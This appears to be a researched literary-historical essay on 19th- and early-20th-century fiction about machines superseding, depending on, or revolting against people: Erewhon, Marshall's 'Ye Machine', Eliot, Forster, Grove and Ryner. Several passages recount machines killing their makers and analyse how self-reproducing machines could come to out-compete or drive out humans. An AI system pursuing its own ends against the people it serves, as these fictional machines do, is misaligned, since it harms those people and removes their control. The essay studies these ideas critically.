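The professor wins. He had asked his country to stop all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the past 300 years, though he would have preferred 500. After several years of wrangling, the parties agreed on 271. The last dispute was over a mangle, a laundry press with rollers that was popular with washerwomen. The authorities ruled it dangerous, and the 271-year limit was just long enough to cover it. Machines in use for longer were kept, and the law forbade any further invention.

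The same rule in Britain in 1872 would have set the limit at 1601. It would have banned the telescope, the pendulum clock, the steam engine and the power loom, but allowed printing presses, muskets, windmills and the stocking frame, a type of knitting machine invented in 1589 that many Luddites smashed.

The ban caused great misery, and a reaction followed. "Machinists" and "anti-machinists" fought for many years, and the war reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists won and wiped out the other side. They wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and books. During the fighting, however, the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion had insisted that the anti-machinists use every modern weapon, and had invented new ones. Butler adds that the same professors kept the victors from carrying their principles further and destroying the remaining tools.

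### Was the ban worth it?

The best argument for the ban is about timing. The professor says that he fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that already exists, and that giving up machines will hurt more the longer people wait. If he is right, a country that may one day need to give up machines should do so early.

But the professor's own estimates do not justify the hurry. He talks of what machines may become in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years. On that timescale, spending another fifty years looking for a less violent method would hardly have increased the danger, although it would have made the eventual ban more disruptive. On the evidence he gives them, the Erewhonians were badly wrong to sacrifice half their people to prevent a future in which, as far as he claims, machines would kill nobody.

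The ban would look different if the professor had predicted extinction. If we count only the people then alive, a ban that kills half of them is worth it when it prevents a better-than-even chance that all of them will die. If later generations count too, a much smaller chance would be enough. The professor gives no estimate of that chance, and he could not have known how many people the war would kill.

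His fear of rapid change also does not require anyone to destroy machines he considers harmless, because forbidding improvements would stop the change. A stricter government might also destroy the machines that make other machines, so that nobody could easily start again, but that would not justify taking away a washerwoman's mangle. A machine's age is a poor guide to its danger, but a court can find out when people began using it far more easily than it can decide what its descendants might become.

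The law enforces the ban by treating inventors as if they had typhus fever, one of the worst crimes in a country that punishes illness. By the narrator's time, the ban lasts because people no longer want machines, not because they have forgotten how to make them. Scholars have dug up the old machines and worked out what most of them did, but they study them as an English antiquarian might study flint arrowheads. Officials confiscate the narrator's watch for a museum, but they are lenient with him because nobody breaks this law any more.

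The mountains also protect Erewhon. According to the professor, whoever neglects machines falls behind in competition, so if only one country banned them, it would be at the mercy of its neighbours. Erewhon has effectively no neighbours until the narrator arrives. The Erewhonians shoot with crossbows. At the end of the book, the narrator sells shares in a company that plans to convert them to Christianity and profit from their labour on Queensland sugar plantations.

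### Marshall's learning machine

The professor never explains how a machine could learn, or how machines could evolve if nobody changed their designs. Alfred Marshall had already tried to answer both questions in "Ye Machine", written when he was a young fellow of St John's College, Cambridge, where Butler had been a student. He read the paper to the Grote Club, a small discussion society that included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn. Marshall's *Notes Taken During Discussions at the Grote Club Meetings, February-November 1867* (1996) record the club's discussions.

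Marshall wanted to find out how much of the mind a mechanism could account for. *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains that he thought it could account for everything animals do, but that humans also had self-consciousness. His machine can learn without being conscious, so it does not depend on the professor's most doubtful claim.

The machine has senses, moving parts, and a great many wheels between them. Suppose that the glow of a fire turns one wheel, and that heat on the machine's arm turns a second wheel, which pulls the arm back. It would learn to avoid fire as follows:

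1. The machine reaches into a fire. The glow and the heat turn both wheels at once, so the machine connects them with a light, loose band.
2. The next time it sees a glow, the first wheel turns and the band drags on the second. The second wheel resists, the band slips, and the arm stays where it is.
3. The arm touches the fire and the heat turns the second wheel. Both wheels have again moved together, so the machine tightens the band.
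4. After enough burns the band no longer slips. The glow alone now turns both wheels, and the machine pulls back its arm before it feels any heat.

Psychologists call this associative learning. Marshall also let the machine learn from the good or bad results of its actions. He named its first set of wheels the Cerebellum and the second set, which it used to look ahead, the Cerebrum. With the Cerebrum, a machine thinking of reaching into a fire could work out that it would be burned and decide not to reach.

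If the rule only tightened bands, any two wheels that often turned together would end up joined, whether or not one event had anything to do with the other. Eventually so many wheels would be locked together that the machine would respond to everything in the same way. A workable rule would also have to loosen the bands that led to wrong predictions.

Marshall took the machine's ability to copy itself from the theologian William Paley, who had imagined a watch that produced other watches. If one copy happens to have bands that grip a little sooner, it learns more quickly where to find fuel. It then runs longer, has time to make more copies, and passes the quicker grip on to them.

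A small advantage in reproduction is enough for improved machines to become far more common than ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary machine leaves one copy on average before it wears out, and an improved one leaves 1.1. If the two kinds start out equally common, the improved machines will outnumber the others by more than a hundred to one after fifty generations. And if each machine copied its bands at the tightness they had reached, its offspring would inherit what it had learned.

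Selection without a buyer or breeder is more dangerous than anything in *Erewhon*, because it favours the machines that get fuel, even if people want the same fuel. Marshall himself was hopeful, and thought natural selection might lead the machines to cooperate, talk to one another and even develop sympathy and a moral character. Selection could well favour sympathy among machines that depended on one another's help, but it would not favour sympathy for people whose help they did not need.

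Marshall does not show how a machine could build a copy of something as complicated as itself. Butler's idea of a city of machines helps, because no single machine then has to contain a whole factory. But combining the two ideas creates a problem, because if the city's diggers, furnaces and lathes each competed for coal, a digger that kept all the coal would outlast the others and ruin the city. Worker bees have little to gain by such behaviour, since few of them breed and their genes mostly survive through the queen's offspring. Selection could improve a city of machines in the same way only if whole cities copied themselves and competed with other cities.

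### Was Butler joking?

The first edition of *Erewhon* sold out in about three weeks, and some reviewers thought the machine chapters were making fun of Darwin. Butler quickly denied it. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project), he said the chapters put forward an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first developed "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily an ingenious person can defend nonsense. He had in mind *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing its doctrines with the workings of nature. He had hidden this aim because the novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear, and because an explanation would have made the argument less plausible and less funny.

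Butler visited the Darwins later that month. In a second letter, *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, he reported that a new preface would set him straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines". In the preface, he says that nothing could be further from his intention than to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. He is also surprised that no reviewer had guessed the real target of such a "specious misuse of analogy", which he still declines to name.

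The letters are not conclusive. Butler admired Darwin, feared that he had offended him, and had good reason to name someone else as the target of his satire. He also mentions the bishop only to explain why he put the idea into *Erewhon*, so the letters don't show that he was thinking of the *Analogy* when he wrote to the *Press* in 1863.

The bishop's book, however, contains similar arguments. He reasons that since worms turn into flies, people may survive death in a very different form, while the professor reasons that since caterpillars turn into butterflies, machines may reproduce in a way quite unlike animals. The bishop compares our eyes to spectacles, as instruments the mind looks through and could do without, and the professor asks what an eye is "but a machine for the little creature that sits behind" it. Both also rely heavily on the fact that nobody can prove them wrong.

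Some of the jokes are obvious from the novel itself. The professor's subject is imaginary cases, his final appeal conflicts with his own account of human descent, and his campaign ends in a quarrel about laundry. The narrator says in a footnote that he does not believe the theory.

Yet Butler wrote about machines four times in nine years, which suggests that he wasn't only joking. In the 1901 preface he says that the idea of machines as limbs led him to the theory in *Life and Habit* (1877) that instincts are memories inherited from earlier generations. He believed this theory to be "quite sound". The zoologist Marcus Hartog, in his introduction to Butler's *Unconscious Memory* (1910), also describes "The Book of the Machines" as foreshadowing the later theory. Butler seems to have taken the reply, that machines are limbs, more seriously than the attack on machines, although the attack wins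 in the novel.

Other critics read the chapters as a response to industry. Monti (2024), in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, discusses them alongside the "Machinery Question", the British debate about machines taking workers' jobs, and Karl Marx's notes on automatic machinery from 1857–58. Butler cannot have read those notes, which were not published until 1939, but he shared some of Marx's concerns. The professor argues that the engine driver obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, then asks whether "those who drive the driver" are free. The narrator leaves out what follows, saying that the argument becomes obscure, so if Butler meant it as satire on industry, he stopped just as he reached the employers.

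In *The Rise of the Mechanimal*, Long (2020) connects Butler's machines with the British Empire, arguing that Butler treated machines as extensions of the self and mechanical ingenuity as a British strength. This reading fits "Lucubratio Ebria", where Butler contrasts a well-equipped Englishman with an "Australian savage" who has only a rug and a javelin. It is less helpful for explaining the ban on machines, since the Erewhonians are happy to do without that strength.

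The first reviewers' preferred reading, that Butler was mocking Darwin's theory, has the least support. Butler had defended Darwin in the *Press*, and their bitter quarrel began only some years after *Erewhon*. He could also have been mocking a bad use of the theory rather than the theory itself.

If Butler was joking, readers cannot take his word for the premises of his argument. They usually assume that a serious writer has tried to get his facts right and has left out the steps he knows to be weak. A satirist may choose a premise because it sounds convincing, and may leave in a false step on purpose. Every part of the professor's case therefore needs checking, and the potato example and the appeal to honour turn out to be weak. But the idea that machines can reproduce as a group does not depend on whether Butler believed it, and neither does the warning that machines become harder to give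 up as more people rely on them.

The joke can discredit the bishop's kind of reasoning only if readers find the conclusion ridiculous and then look for the errors that led to it. Readers who think machines really might replace people one day won't find it ridiculous, and may accept the bad steps in the argument along with the good ones.

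## Decline through dependence: George Eliot and E. M. Forster

Butler's professor feared that people would become unable to give up their machines, and his critic feared that their bodies would waste away. Decline through dependence combines the two fears. Machines do the work well, so people stop doing it and lose strength and skill until they cannot live without the machines. People can be dependent without being weak. Victorian England would have starved without steam, but its people could still dig, sew and build a wall.

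George Eliot (Mary Ann Evans) described this decline in *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), the seventeenth chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. Thirty years later E. M. Forster built a whole story on a similar idea. Eliot's machines carry on without people, whereas the machinery in Forster's story breaks down and nobody knows how to mend it.

### Trost and the narrator

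In Eliot's chapter, the narrator, Theophrastus, argues with a friend called Trost (German for "consolation"). The narrator hates to see people earn a living by "extremely unpleasant and disfiguring work". Trost assures him that "all this will soon be done by machinery", which will free people for loftier things. But Trost expects the machines to do so much that the narrator starts to worry about everyone who is not fit for loftier things.

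A machine at the Bank of England adds to his worry. It weighs gold sovereigns one by one and separates the underweight coins from the good ones. He calls it "a shrewd implacable little steel Rhadamanthus", after a judge of the dead in Greek myth. The machine was hardly new, and Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a balance invented by William Cotton, a governor of the Bank, and in development since 1842.

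The narrator has also heard of a machine for drawing the right conclusion. He probably means the "logic piano" that the economist William Stanley Jevons showed to the Royal Society in 1870. The user entered premises on a keyboard, and the machine removed every combination of terms that contradicted them. The narrator expects somebody to improve it into "an automaton for finding true premises". That would be a far bigger step than he suggests, because Jevons's machine only followed rules, and finding out whether a premise is true usually requires observation.

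Trost replies that machines are slaves and limbs. People must build them, feed them and read their dials, so machines cannot replace us: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator reminds him that he has also said that better machines will need less and less tending, in which case they may eventually supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Trost's two claims can both be true if the need for people shrinks without reaching zero, but he doesn't explain why it would stop before then, and the narrator doesn't explain why it would disappear entirely.

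Trost then tries a better argument. He says that if someone could clear all of London's refuse by pressing a brass button now and then, many minds would be free to study what the new instruments reveal, which would be enough to occupy stronger minds than the narrator's for ages. The history of science supports him up to a point, because the telescope gave astronomers much more to do. But this does not show that people will be the best at doing the new work.

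The narrator's last speech describes the decline in stages. As machines take over, people have less need to use their energies, and their numbers fall. Most become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and have a few sickly children. The inventors and thinkers last longer, but they wear out their nerves trying to follow the machines' discoveries and "subside like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". By then some machine can find its own materials and copy itself "by some process of fission or budding", and natural selection removes the remaining people.

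The machines' self-copying is the less convincing half of the narrator's scenario. They reproduce by fission and budding, as microbes and yeast do. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Shadows of the Coming Race* finds it odd that Eliot overlooked factories, which were already using machines to make machines. Butler's city of machines, in which many kinds produce one another, would have been a more plausible model for her narrator to use.

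The account of bodily decline also needs some correction. Children do not inherit the effects of their parents' idleness, though many Victorians, Darwin included, believed they could. A clerk who never lifts anything has children with ordinary muscles. A species can lose a faculty it no longer needs, as some cave fish have lost their eyes, but this takes thousands of generations. Skills disappear much faster, because every generation has to learn them again. If no one teaches children to grow food, a country's people can lose the skill within a lifetime while remaining healthy.

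### Successors that feel nothing

Most of what Eliot's narrator has said so far would have been familiar to Butler's readers. His new premise is that consciousness is "an idle parasite", which people value only out of prejudice. He thinks machines will do better without it, whereas Butler's professor had argued that they might become conscious.

Eliot's narrator imagines a parliament of machines. One "honourable instrument" discharges a current at another, "entirely without animosity", which alters the Estimates (the government's spending plans) and, in turn, the Funds (government bonds). The narrator remarks that people call the Funds "sensitive" by "a vain analogy". A bond price can respond to a rumour of war within minutes, but it feels no fear. His future Earth is full of such responses, with "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", and no consciousness "even to enjoy the silence".

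This is a different loss from the death of humanity alone. Butler expected the machines to be better than people, and someone who believed him might take comfort in them, as parents do in children who will outlive them. Eliot's machines offer no such comfort, because they feel nothing and so nothing can go well or badly for them. Monti finds Eliot's ending gloomier than Mary Shelley's story of the last man on Earth, in which Verney is still alive to miss everyone.

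It is harder to say whether the mute planet is worse than a dead one, since nobody on either suffers or is happy. But a planet left to plants and animals would still have creatures that enjoy the sun, and might one day produce others that could speak and mean what they said. Machines that filled the planet would leave no room for such creatures. The loss would also be easy to miss while it was happening, because debates would continue and budgets would still be passed.

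Some people would not consider this a loss. The narrator lists ridding the Earth of "screaming consciousnesses" as one of the machines' advantages. Brande, who wants to destroy the world in Cromie's novel because he thinks pain outweighs pleasure, would have welcomed that. But anyone who thinks most lives are worth living also has to count the happiness that would disappear with the pain.

### Is consciousness a handicap?

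The narrator calls consciousness both idle and a burden, but these claims are inconsistent. If consciousness has no effect on what the body does, it cannot slow the body down, and a machine gains nothing by lacking it. A consciousness that is a burden does have effects, some of which may be useful.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had made the first claim famous in 1874, when he compared consciousness to the whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without helping it. Eliot certainly knew the debate. *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that her partner, George Henry Lewes, had published a long discussion of whether animals are machines in 1877. Huxley's comparison also suggests a possible answer to her narrator's problem, because a whistle uses steam even though it turns no wheels. Perhaps the brain uses energy to produce consciousness and gets no benefit from it. Nobody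 knows how much energy. Under deep anaesthesia a person's brain uses roughly half as much as usual, but the person has stopped thinking as well as feeling, so the drop may have little to do with feeling.

There is also evidence that feelings affect behaviour. The American philosopher William James pointed out in 1879 that people mostly enjoy what is good for them, such as food, and are hurt by what harms them, such as burns. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, natural selection could not have produced this match, and a burn might just as well have been pleasant.

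James's argument is a good reason to think that consciousness helps animals, but it does not show that machines would need it. Aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds need. Marshall's imaginary machine learned to avoid fire using only wheels and bands, and the balance at the Bank could outdo a clerk partly because it never got bored.

Most of the narrator's argument does not depend on unconscious machines being more efficient than conscious ones. Machines that could feed, mend and copy themselves might replace people whether or not they felt anything. He needs unconscious machines only for the silence at the end, and even there they would only have to be as efficient as conscious ones. Neither buyers nor natural selection would then favour machines that feel, so the silence would be avoided only if consciousness came automatically with the ability to do something as complicated as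 debating a budget. The narrator assumes that it does not, and philosophers still disagree about this.

### "Nobody really holds them"

Trost calls all this absurd. The narrator answers that it follows from the premises. When Trost asks whose premises they are, the narrator says that they seem to be "flying about in the air with other germs" and adds, "Nobody really holds them." He compares holding them to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running away from an explosion. A man may tell a dinner party that his consciousness never affects what he does, but he still runs from a bursting boiler because he is frightened. Eliot seems to be mocking people who repeated a fashionable theory without living by it.

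Eliot was therefore not making a straightforward forecast. Small argues that she foresaw the debate about machines more than the machines themselves. Small takes the historian Aaron Benanav's list of the habits of modern writing about automation and finds three of them in Eliot: the claims that machines are already putting people out of work, that a machine doing one narrow job well is a sign that machines will soon do everything, and that the result will be either a paradise or a nightmare. In Small's view both speakers reason badly, and Eliot meant them to. The narrator leaps from processes that nobody understands to what "must" follow, while Trost promises that abolishing drudgery will bring the leisure to study the "spiral vortices" that produce epic poems.

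Small uses this to answer another critic, James Buzard, who wondered whether Eliot shared her narrator's wish to see self-important humanity disappear. Small is surely right that nobody should take the narrator's ranting for Eliot's opinion. But the narrator, though ridiculous, does find a real gap in Trost's argument, even if both of them exaggerate.

### Did Eliot copy *Erewhon*?

*Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that Butler accused Eliot of having "cribbed" his novel, though his friend Eliza Savage may have suggested this to him in a letter of September 1879. The two books are certainly similar. Both have machines that reproduce, bodies that waste away, and an opponent who says that machines are only limbs.

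Eliot's title, however, points to another novel, *The Coming Race* (1871) by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton, in which a superior people living underground may one day replace us. Butler had himself been suspected of plagiarism. When *Erewhon* appeared anonymously in 1872, many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel, and sales fell by 90 per cent once they learned Butler was the author. The literary scholar Marc Redfield has asked whether Eliot was plagiarising a supposed plagiarist as a joke.

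Eliot had plenty of other sources. She read the *Origin* within days of its publication, knew Darwin, and had been a close friend of the evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer since the 1850s. Butler was also not the only writer to treat machines as limbs. Small compares the chapter with an 1877 book by the German philosopher Ernst Kapp, who treated tools as projections of human organs, though there is no record that Eliot owned it. Eliot may well have had *Erewhon* in mind, since she filled her last book with allusions, but nobody has proved it. She cannot have found the silent, unfeeling successors in "The Book of the Machines", which argues that machines could come to speak and feel.

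### "The Machine Stops"

Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909, reprinted in *The Eternal Moment, and Other Stories*, 1928) is set in a distant future when almost everyone lives underground, alone in a small six-sided room. One worldwide Machine supplies air, light, food, music and conversation at the touch of a button. Vashti, a toothless, hairless woman "with a face as white as a fungus", gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music to people she never meets. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the world and wants to see her in person.

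In Forster's story, the authorities breed people for weakness. They kill any baby who looks likely to grow strong, and they refuse to let Kuno become a father. This makes Forster's decline more believable than Eliot's, since it does not require children to inherit their parents' idleness. Kuno, who is unusually strong, trains for his escape to the surface until he can hold a pillow at arm's length for several minutes.

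Knowledge has declined too. The engineers who designed the Machine are long dead, and each of their successors has mastered only part of their instructions. People serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". They have also stopped checking what they believe. Lecturers on the sea used to put on respirators and visit it. After the Central Committee abolishes respirators, they compile their lectures from earlier ones, and one of them recommends ideas "if possible tenth-hand". Everybody is sure that nothing but a few ferns can live on the surface. Kuno has seen a woman there, but Vashti decides he is mad.

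The breakdown starts with odd sighs in the music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, and learns that her complaint must go through the committee she is complaining about. The fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks, and people grumble at first, then get used to it. When the beds fail to appear, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. A lecturer asks the public to wait patiently for its recovery. Finally communication, light and air fail, and the people underground die in the dark.

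### An accident made fatal by dependence

The end of Forster's world is an accident. Nobody sabotages the Machine, although frightened people look for a culprit, and the Machine does not attack anyone. This disaster is far more plausible than Kennedy's exploding boiler, which needed an impossible amount of energy. Forster's Machine kills people by stopping, and any machine can stop. The size of the disaster depends on how many people rely on the machine.

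The danger also depends on whether all the cities rely on the same machine. Suppose a hundred cities each had their own machine, and each machine had a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given century. On average, one city would be lost in that century. If all hundred shared a single machine with the same chance of failing, the average loss would be the same, but there would be a one in a hundred chance of losing every city at once. With separate machines that failed independently, the chance of losing every city would be almost zero, and the surviving cities could help the one in trouble.

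Forster also removes every other means of escape. The Mending Apparatus is part of the Machine it repairs, so both can fail together, like a steamboat's engine and its pumps. There are no respirators left. During the crisis the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, although it is in France. People had plenty of warning, but they only got used to each fault and put up with the next.

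*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, treats the Mending Apparatus as an early picture of a machine that maintains itself. Eliot's narrator needed such a machine to explain how machines could outlast people. Forster's fails, so his Machine does not replace humanity. Trost had said that machines would stop when people died out, but in Forster's story the people underground die because the Machine stops.

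Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, argues that Forster misread his own story, "The Machine Stops". The narrator blames people for adapting to the Machine, but Jonsson thinks they die because they have adapted to one narrow, unreliable way of living and cannot change when it fails. Jonsson's explanation is better. It suggests that people could keep their machines if they also kept spares, engineers who understood them, and respirators for going to the surface.

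Those precautions would not satisfy Kuno, who objects to the way people live. He says the Machine has robbed people of touch and the sense of space, and that it develops "but not on our lines". Jonsson concedes that this society has ended hunger, war and material inequality, and that some readers might enjoy living in it. Vashti believes she is growing more spiritual, yet after a bad lecture she sometimes applies for euthanasia. If the Machine had run for ever, the story would still describe a decline, though people would disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

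Humanity survives because some people live on the surface. Vashti predicts that "some fool will start the Machine again", and Kuno replies that humanity has learnt its lesson. He has no grounds for saying so, because the people who have just learnt it are dying all round him, and those on the surface never made the mistake that taught it.

### Forster's debt to Butler

Forster read *Erewhon* in 1905, four years before he published "The Machine Stops". He was working as a tutor in Germany, and on 9 April he wrote to his mother that his employer had lent him the book and that he was enjoying it. The letter is quoted in UK RED, a database of what British people read. He later attended the Erewhon Dinners, which Butler's friend Henry Festing Jones organised each year from 1908 to 1914. According to the London Review of Books' *Samuel Butler*, his publisher offered him £25 for a book about Butler.

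Forster acknowledged his debt to Butler publicly, but in general terms. *Letters from E.M. Forster to Henry Festing Jones (1909-13)*, from St John's College, Cambridge, recounts a broadcast in which he named Butler, Jane Austen and Marcel Proust among the writers who had most influenced him. He valued Butler more for his "independent mind" than for being right about any particular thing. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that he also admired Butler's technique of "muddling up the actual and the impossible". None of these remarks mentions "The Machine Stops".

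In a 1947 preface, Forster called the story "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells". Flaherty (2020) identifies this heaven as Wells's *A Modern Utopia* and finds that *The Machine Stops* answers it at almost every level. The case that Forster also drew on *Erewhon* for the story rests on the letter of 1905 and on the wasted bodies in both works. But he could also have taken the wasted bodies from Wells, whose *The Time Machine* (1895) had already shown the Eloi, a small and feeble people whose ancestors had made life too comfortable.

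## Machines that rebel: Grove, Ryner and other stories of revolt

Forster's Machine kills people but wants nothing from them. In a full revolt, machines supersede people and also want something their owners do not, have a grievance, and use violence. The professor in Butler's *Erewhon* rules this out. He expects people to accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing more cheaply, and thinks the change will come too gradually for any "clashing of desires" to end in a fight. An author who wanted a fight had to explain what the machines desired and how they came to desire it, and few early authors explained both.

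### Two machines that kill their makers

Herman Melville published "The Bell-Tower" in an American magazine in 1855, eight years before Butler's letter. Bannadonna, a brilliant builder in a southern European city, is constructing a bell tower three hundred feet high. When his men shrink from the molten metal for the bell, he kills one of them with a blow, and the city pardons him. He then secretly makes a metal figure that will slide along a track each hour and strike the bell with its manacled arms. On the first day, he is bent over the bell retouching an engraved face at one o'clock, when the figure arrives on schedule and strikes him dead.

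The figure kills Bannadonna because he is in the way of the work he built it to do, and it has no will of its own. Melville's narrator remarks that "the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord" and killed him by obeying. The death is an industrial accident, though Melville tells it in the language of rebellion. The narrator also reports a belief that Bannadonna meant the figure to be the model for a race of iron servants, but Bannadonna dies before he can make a second one.

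In Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master*, published in a San Francisco newspaper in 1899 and available from Standard Ebooks, the inventor Moxon tells a friend that machines think. Like Butler's professor, he argues from plants. He describes a eucalyptus root that followed an old drain until it met a stone wall, crept along the wall to a gap where a stone had fallen out, went through, and returned to the drain on the other side. Moxon says this proves that plants think, but his friend objects that they were talking about machines.

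Moxon eventually answers that consciousness comes from rhythm, but if that were true, every pendulum clock would have a mind. The root can also reach water without a mind, because roots grow and branch where they meet moisture and stop where they don't.

During this conversation Moxon visits his workshop and comes back with scratches on his face. He says a machine in there lost its temper. Later that night the friend finds him playing chess against a squat automaton. Moxon calls checkmate and steps back. The friend hears a whirring, as if a catch had slipped off a toothed wheel, and the automaton throws itself across the table and strangles Moxon. The whirring leaves it unclear whether the automaton malfunctions or acts in rage. If it is angry, it is angry about losing a game. It kills only Moxon, who built it and ignored the scratches.

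### A locomotive that feeds itself

Reginald Colebrooke Reade, an architect in the English town of Torquay, imagined a much larger danger. Victorian Research Web's *Reginald Colebrooke Reade* records that he went to Eton and Cambridge, surveyed church property for disrepair, managed a school, and died after falling from a cliff in 1891, aged 37. As "W. Grove" he wrote two novels about a locomotive and what became of it.

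*A Mexican Mystery* (1888) opens in 1864, when the Emperor of Mexico holds a competition for a new locomotive. According to We Are South Devon's *W Grove and the rise of the machines*, the winning engine automatically does jobs that other trains need men for. Its mechanical arms seize trees beside the track, cut them up and load them into the furnace, so it needs no stoker or fuel depot. The inventor is a Mexican genius descended from the Aztec ruler Montezuma. The narrator is a Scottish engineer who has come to build a railway for an expected gold rush.

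The trouble starts when the engine runs short of wood and pulls up the telegraph poles. It is still working as designed, since its maker gave it arms to collect wood along the line. The authorities are angry about the expense, and the inventor soon kills himself. The engine disappears. People find water towers drained overnight and report a demon on the line, which priests fail to exorcise. The engine then begins to burn people as well as trees, and the land along the railway empties.

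RogerBW (2026) points out in *A Mexican Mystery, W Grove* that human bodies would be a very poor fuel. He puts the energy in a body at about 600 million joules, or roughly half as much per kilogram as wood, even after time to dry. A locomotive of the 1860s turned perhaps a twentieth of its heat into work, so at 270 horsepower one victim would keep the engine running for about two and a half minutes. Trees would have been a better fuel, so the killings make more sense as malice, or as a horror that Reade enjoyed writing.

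When people attack the engine, it strikes at them with its arms and scalds them to death with steam. The Scottish engineer tries to starve it by cutting off its wood and water. RogerBW points out that the engineer could have stranded it by cutting the track instead. Summaries of the ending differ. In We Are South Devon's account, hunters damage the engine with elephant guns and it falls into a ravine, though another is rumoured to survive in the mountains, where local tribes worship it and feed it human sacrifices. In RogerBW's account, the engine somehow learns to travel across country and is still at large years later.

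Reade is vague about where the engine's will comes from. RogerBW suggests the reasoning may be that people think by burning food, so an engine that burns wood might think too, though the same reasoning would apply to a kitchen stove. He adds that the engine must have had some kind of perception before anything turned it against people, because otherwise its arms would have waved about at random instead of finding trees.

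### Every engine in America

*The Wreck of a World* (1889) moves the story into the twentieth century. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Grove, William*, the locomotive has by then "infected all sorts of engines with consciousness", and the engines rise against the humans who have come to depend on them. By 1950 the machines have driven people out of the continental United States. The main characters escape to Hawaii and set up a utopia.

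We Are South Devon notes that the original locomotive could also build others of its own kind. Victor Frankenstein feared that his creature would likewise reproduce if it had a mate. Reproduction explains an army of new engines better than infection explains the conversion of old ones, because an engine that builds another can give it arms and whatever it uses to perceive things. An ordinary pump that "catches" consciousness would still have no arms and no parts for perceiving things or making decisions.

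The dependence is more believable, and it explains why people lose. The first novel's method of denying the enemy wood and water works against a single engine because people can do without that engine for a while, but it fails once every engine has rebelled. The United States had more than 150,000 miles of railway in 1889, and its big cities relied on trains for food and coal. A government that cut off the engines' fuel would starve its own people, and it could not send troops to guard the coal mines, because soldiers also travelled by train.

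### A mother looking for her child

Two French authors gave their rebels clearer reasons. In Didier de Chousy's satirical novel *Ignis* (1883), a company sinks a shaft towards the Earth's central fire and builds a city that runs on the heat. Steam-driven mechanical workers called Atmophytes do the labour, and they rebel once they have become capable enough to do without direction. The company's own improvements seem to have given them their will, and their revolt endangers the company and its city.

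Han Ryner was the pen name of Henri Ner, who later became known as an individualist anarchist. In his story *The Revolt of the Machines* (1896), Durdonc, the Great Engineer of Europe, wants to abolish human labour. Tools have already eased manual work, machines have replaced it, and Durdonc's predecessor has built machines that find their own fuel. But people still have to manufacture the machines, so Durdonc designs a locomotive, the Jeanne, that can give birth without a mate.

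The Jeanne has a daughter, the Jeannette, and sings a hymn to the Great Engineer for creating her in his image. When he orders her back to the station, she begs to stay and raise the child. She tells him that when he gave her all the functions of a living being, he also gave her a living being's emotions. He replies that he is "pure Thought" and that they have no time. She refuses to move, so he steals the child while she sleeps.

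She tears across Europe looking for it. Other locomotives hear her, abandon their wagons and join in. After eight days one asks who took the child, and she tells them that the chief of men did. "Men are tyrants," she says. They make engines work, keep them short of fuel, and melt them down when they are old. Millions of locomotives surround Durdonc's palace, and the cannons defending it turn to aim at it. He walks out alone and bares his chest, and the machines fall back, because they are used to obeying him. But he admits that he has dissected the Jeannette to see how a naturally born machine works. The Jeanne crushes him and screams, "I have killed God!"

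The revolt ends there. The other machines fear what might follow, which one of them calls "anarchy", and they go back to work in return for "some apparent satisfaction" that they hope to gain later. The Jeanne wants one limited thing, and Durdonc could have prevented the revolt by giving it to her. Her will is the best explained of any machine's in these stories, though the biology is doubtful. Yeast reproduces without affection, and most fish abandon their eggs. Parents evolved an attachment to their young in species whose young die without care, so Durdonc could presumably have built a locomotive that reproduced without becoming attached to its young.

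### Workers, slaves and colonised peoples

Many readers take rebellious machines as stand-ins for people whose masters treated them as machines. Melville invites this reading of "The Bell-Tower" by prefacing it with lines that compare the powers people harness to "negroes" who serve man sullenly and "while serving, plot revenge". He also puts manacles on the metal figure, though they serve no purpose in ringing a bell. More than three million people were enslaved in the United States when he published the story, and "Benito Cereno", his story of a revolt aboard a slave ship, followed in the same magazine within months.

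Ryner's engines talk like strikers. They complain that they cannot afford their own coal, and in a second English translation they call what they get a wage. They return to work in exchange for a concession that may be worth little, as many strikers have. The theft of the child fits slavery better, since American slaveholders could sell a child away from its mother. The hymn and the cry about killing God point to a third target, religion, as does Durdonc's promise to the Jeanne that she will find her daughter "in a better world".

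When the locomotives run off to search, they carry away their "powerless mechanics", a detail that fits none of these readings. If the engines stand for the workers, it is odd that real railway workers are on board, helpless and on the other side. The Standard Ebooks text of *Erewhon* has the same confusion. The professor describes machines that "turn churlish and refuse to work at all" if people do not meet their terms, much as an employer might describe a strike, but a moment later he treats the people who tend the machines as the slaves.

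Reade's plot is the main evidence for a colonial reading. Rieder (2008), in *Colonialism and the Emergence of Science Fiction*, describes how writers have long imagined colonizers being conquered themselves. In 1809 Washington Irving imagined invaders from the Moon who seize the Earth from its "savages", and in 1898 H. G. Wells asked English readers to compare the Martian invasion with what Europeans had done to the Tasmanians. Reade's plot is similar. A descendant of Montezuma builds the engine in a country ruled by a European emperor, which foreigners are opening up for gold, and the engine eventually drives the settlers out of the United States. SF Encyclopedia finds implicit hints that the engine is an avenging spirit of the ancient Aztecs.

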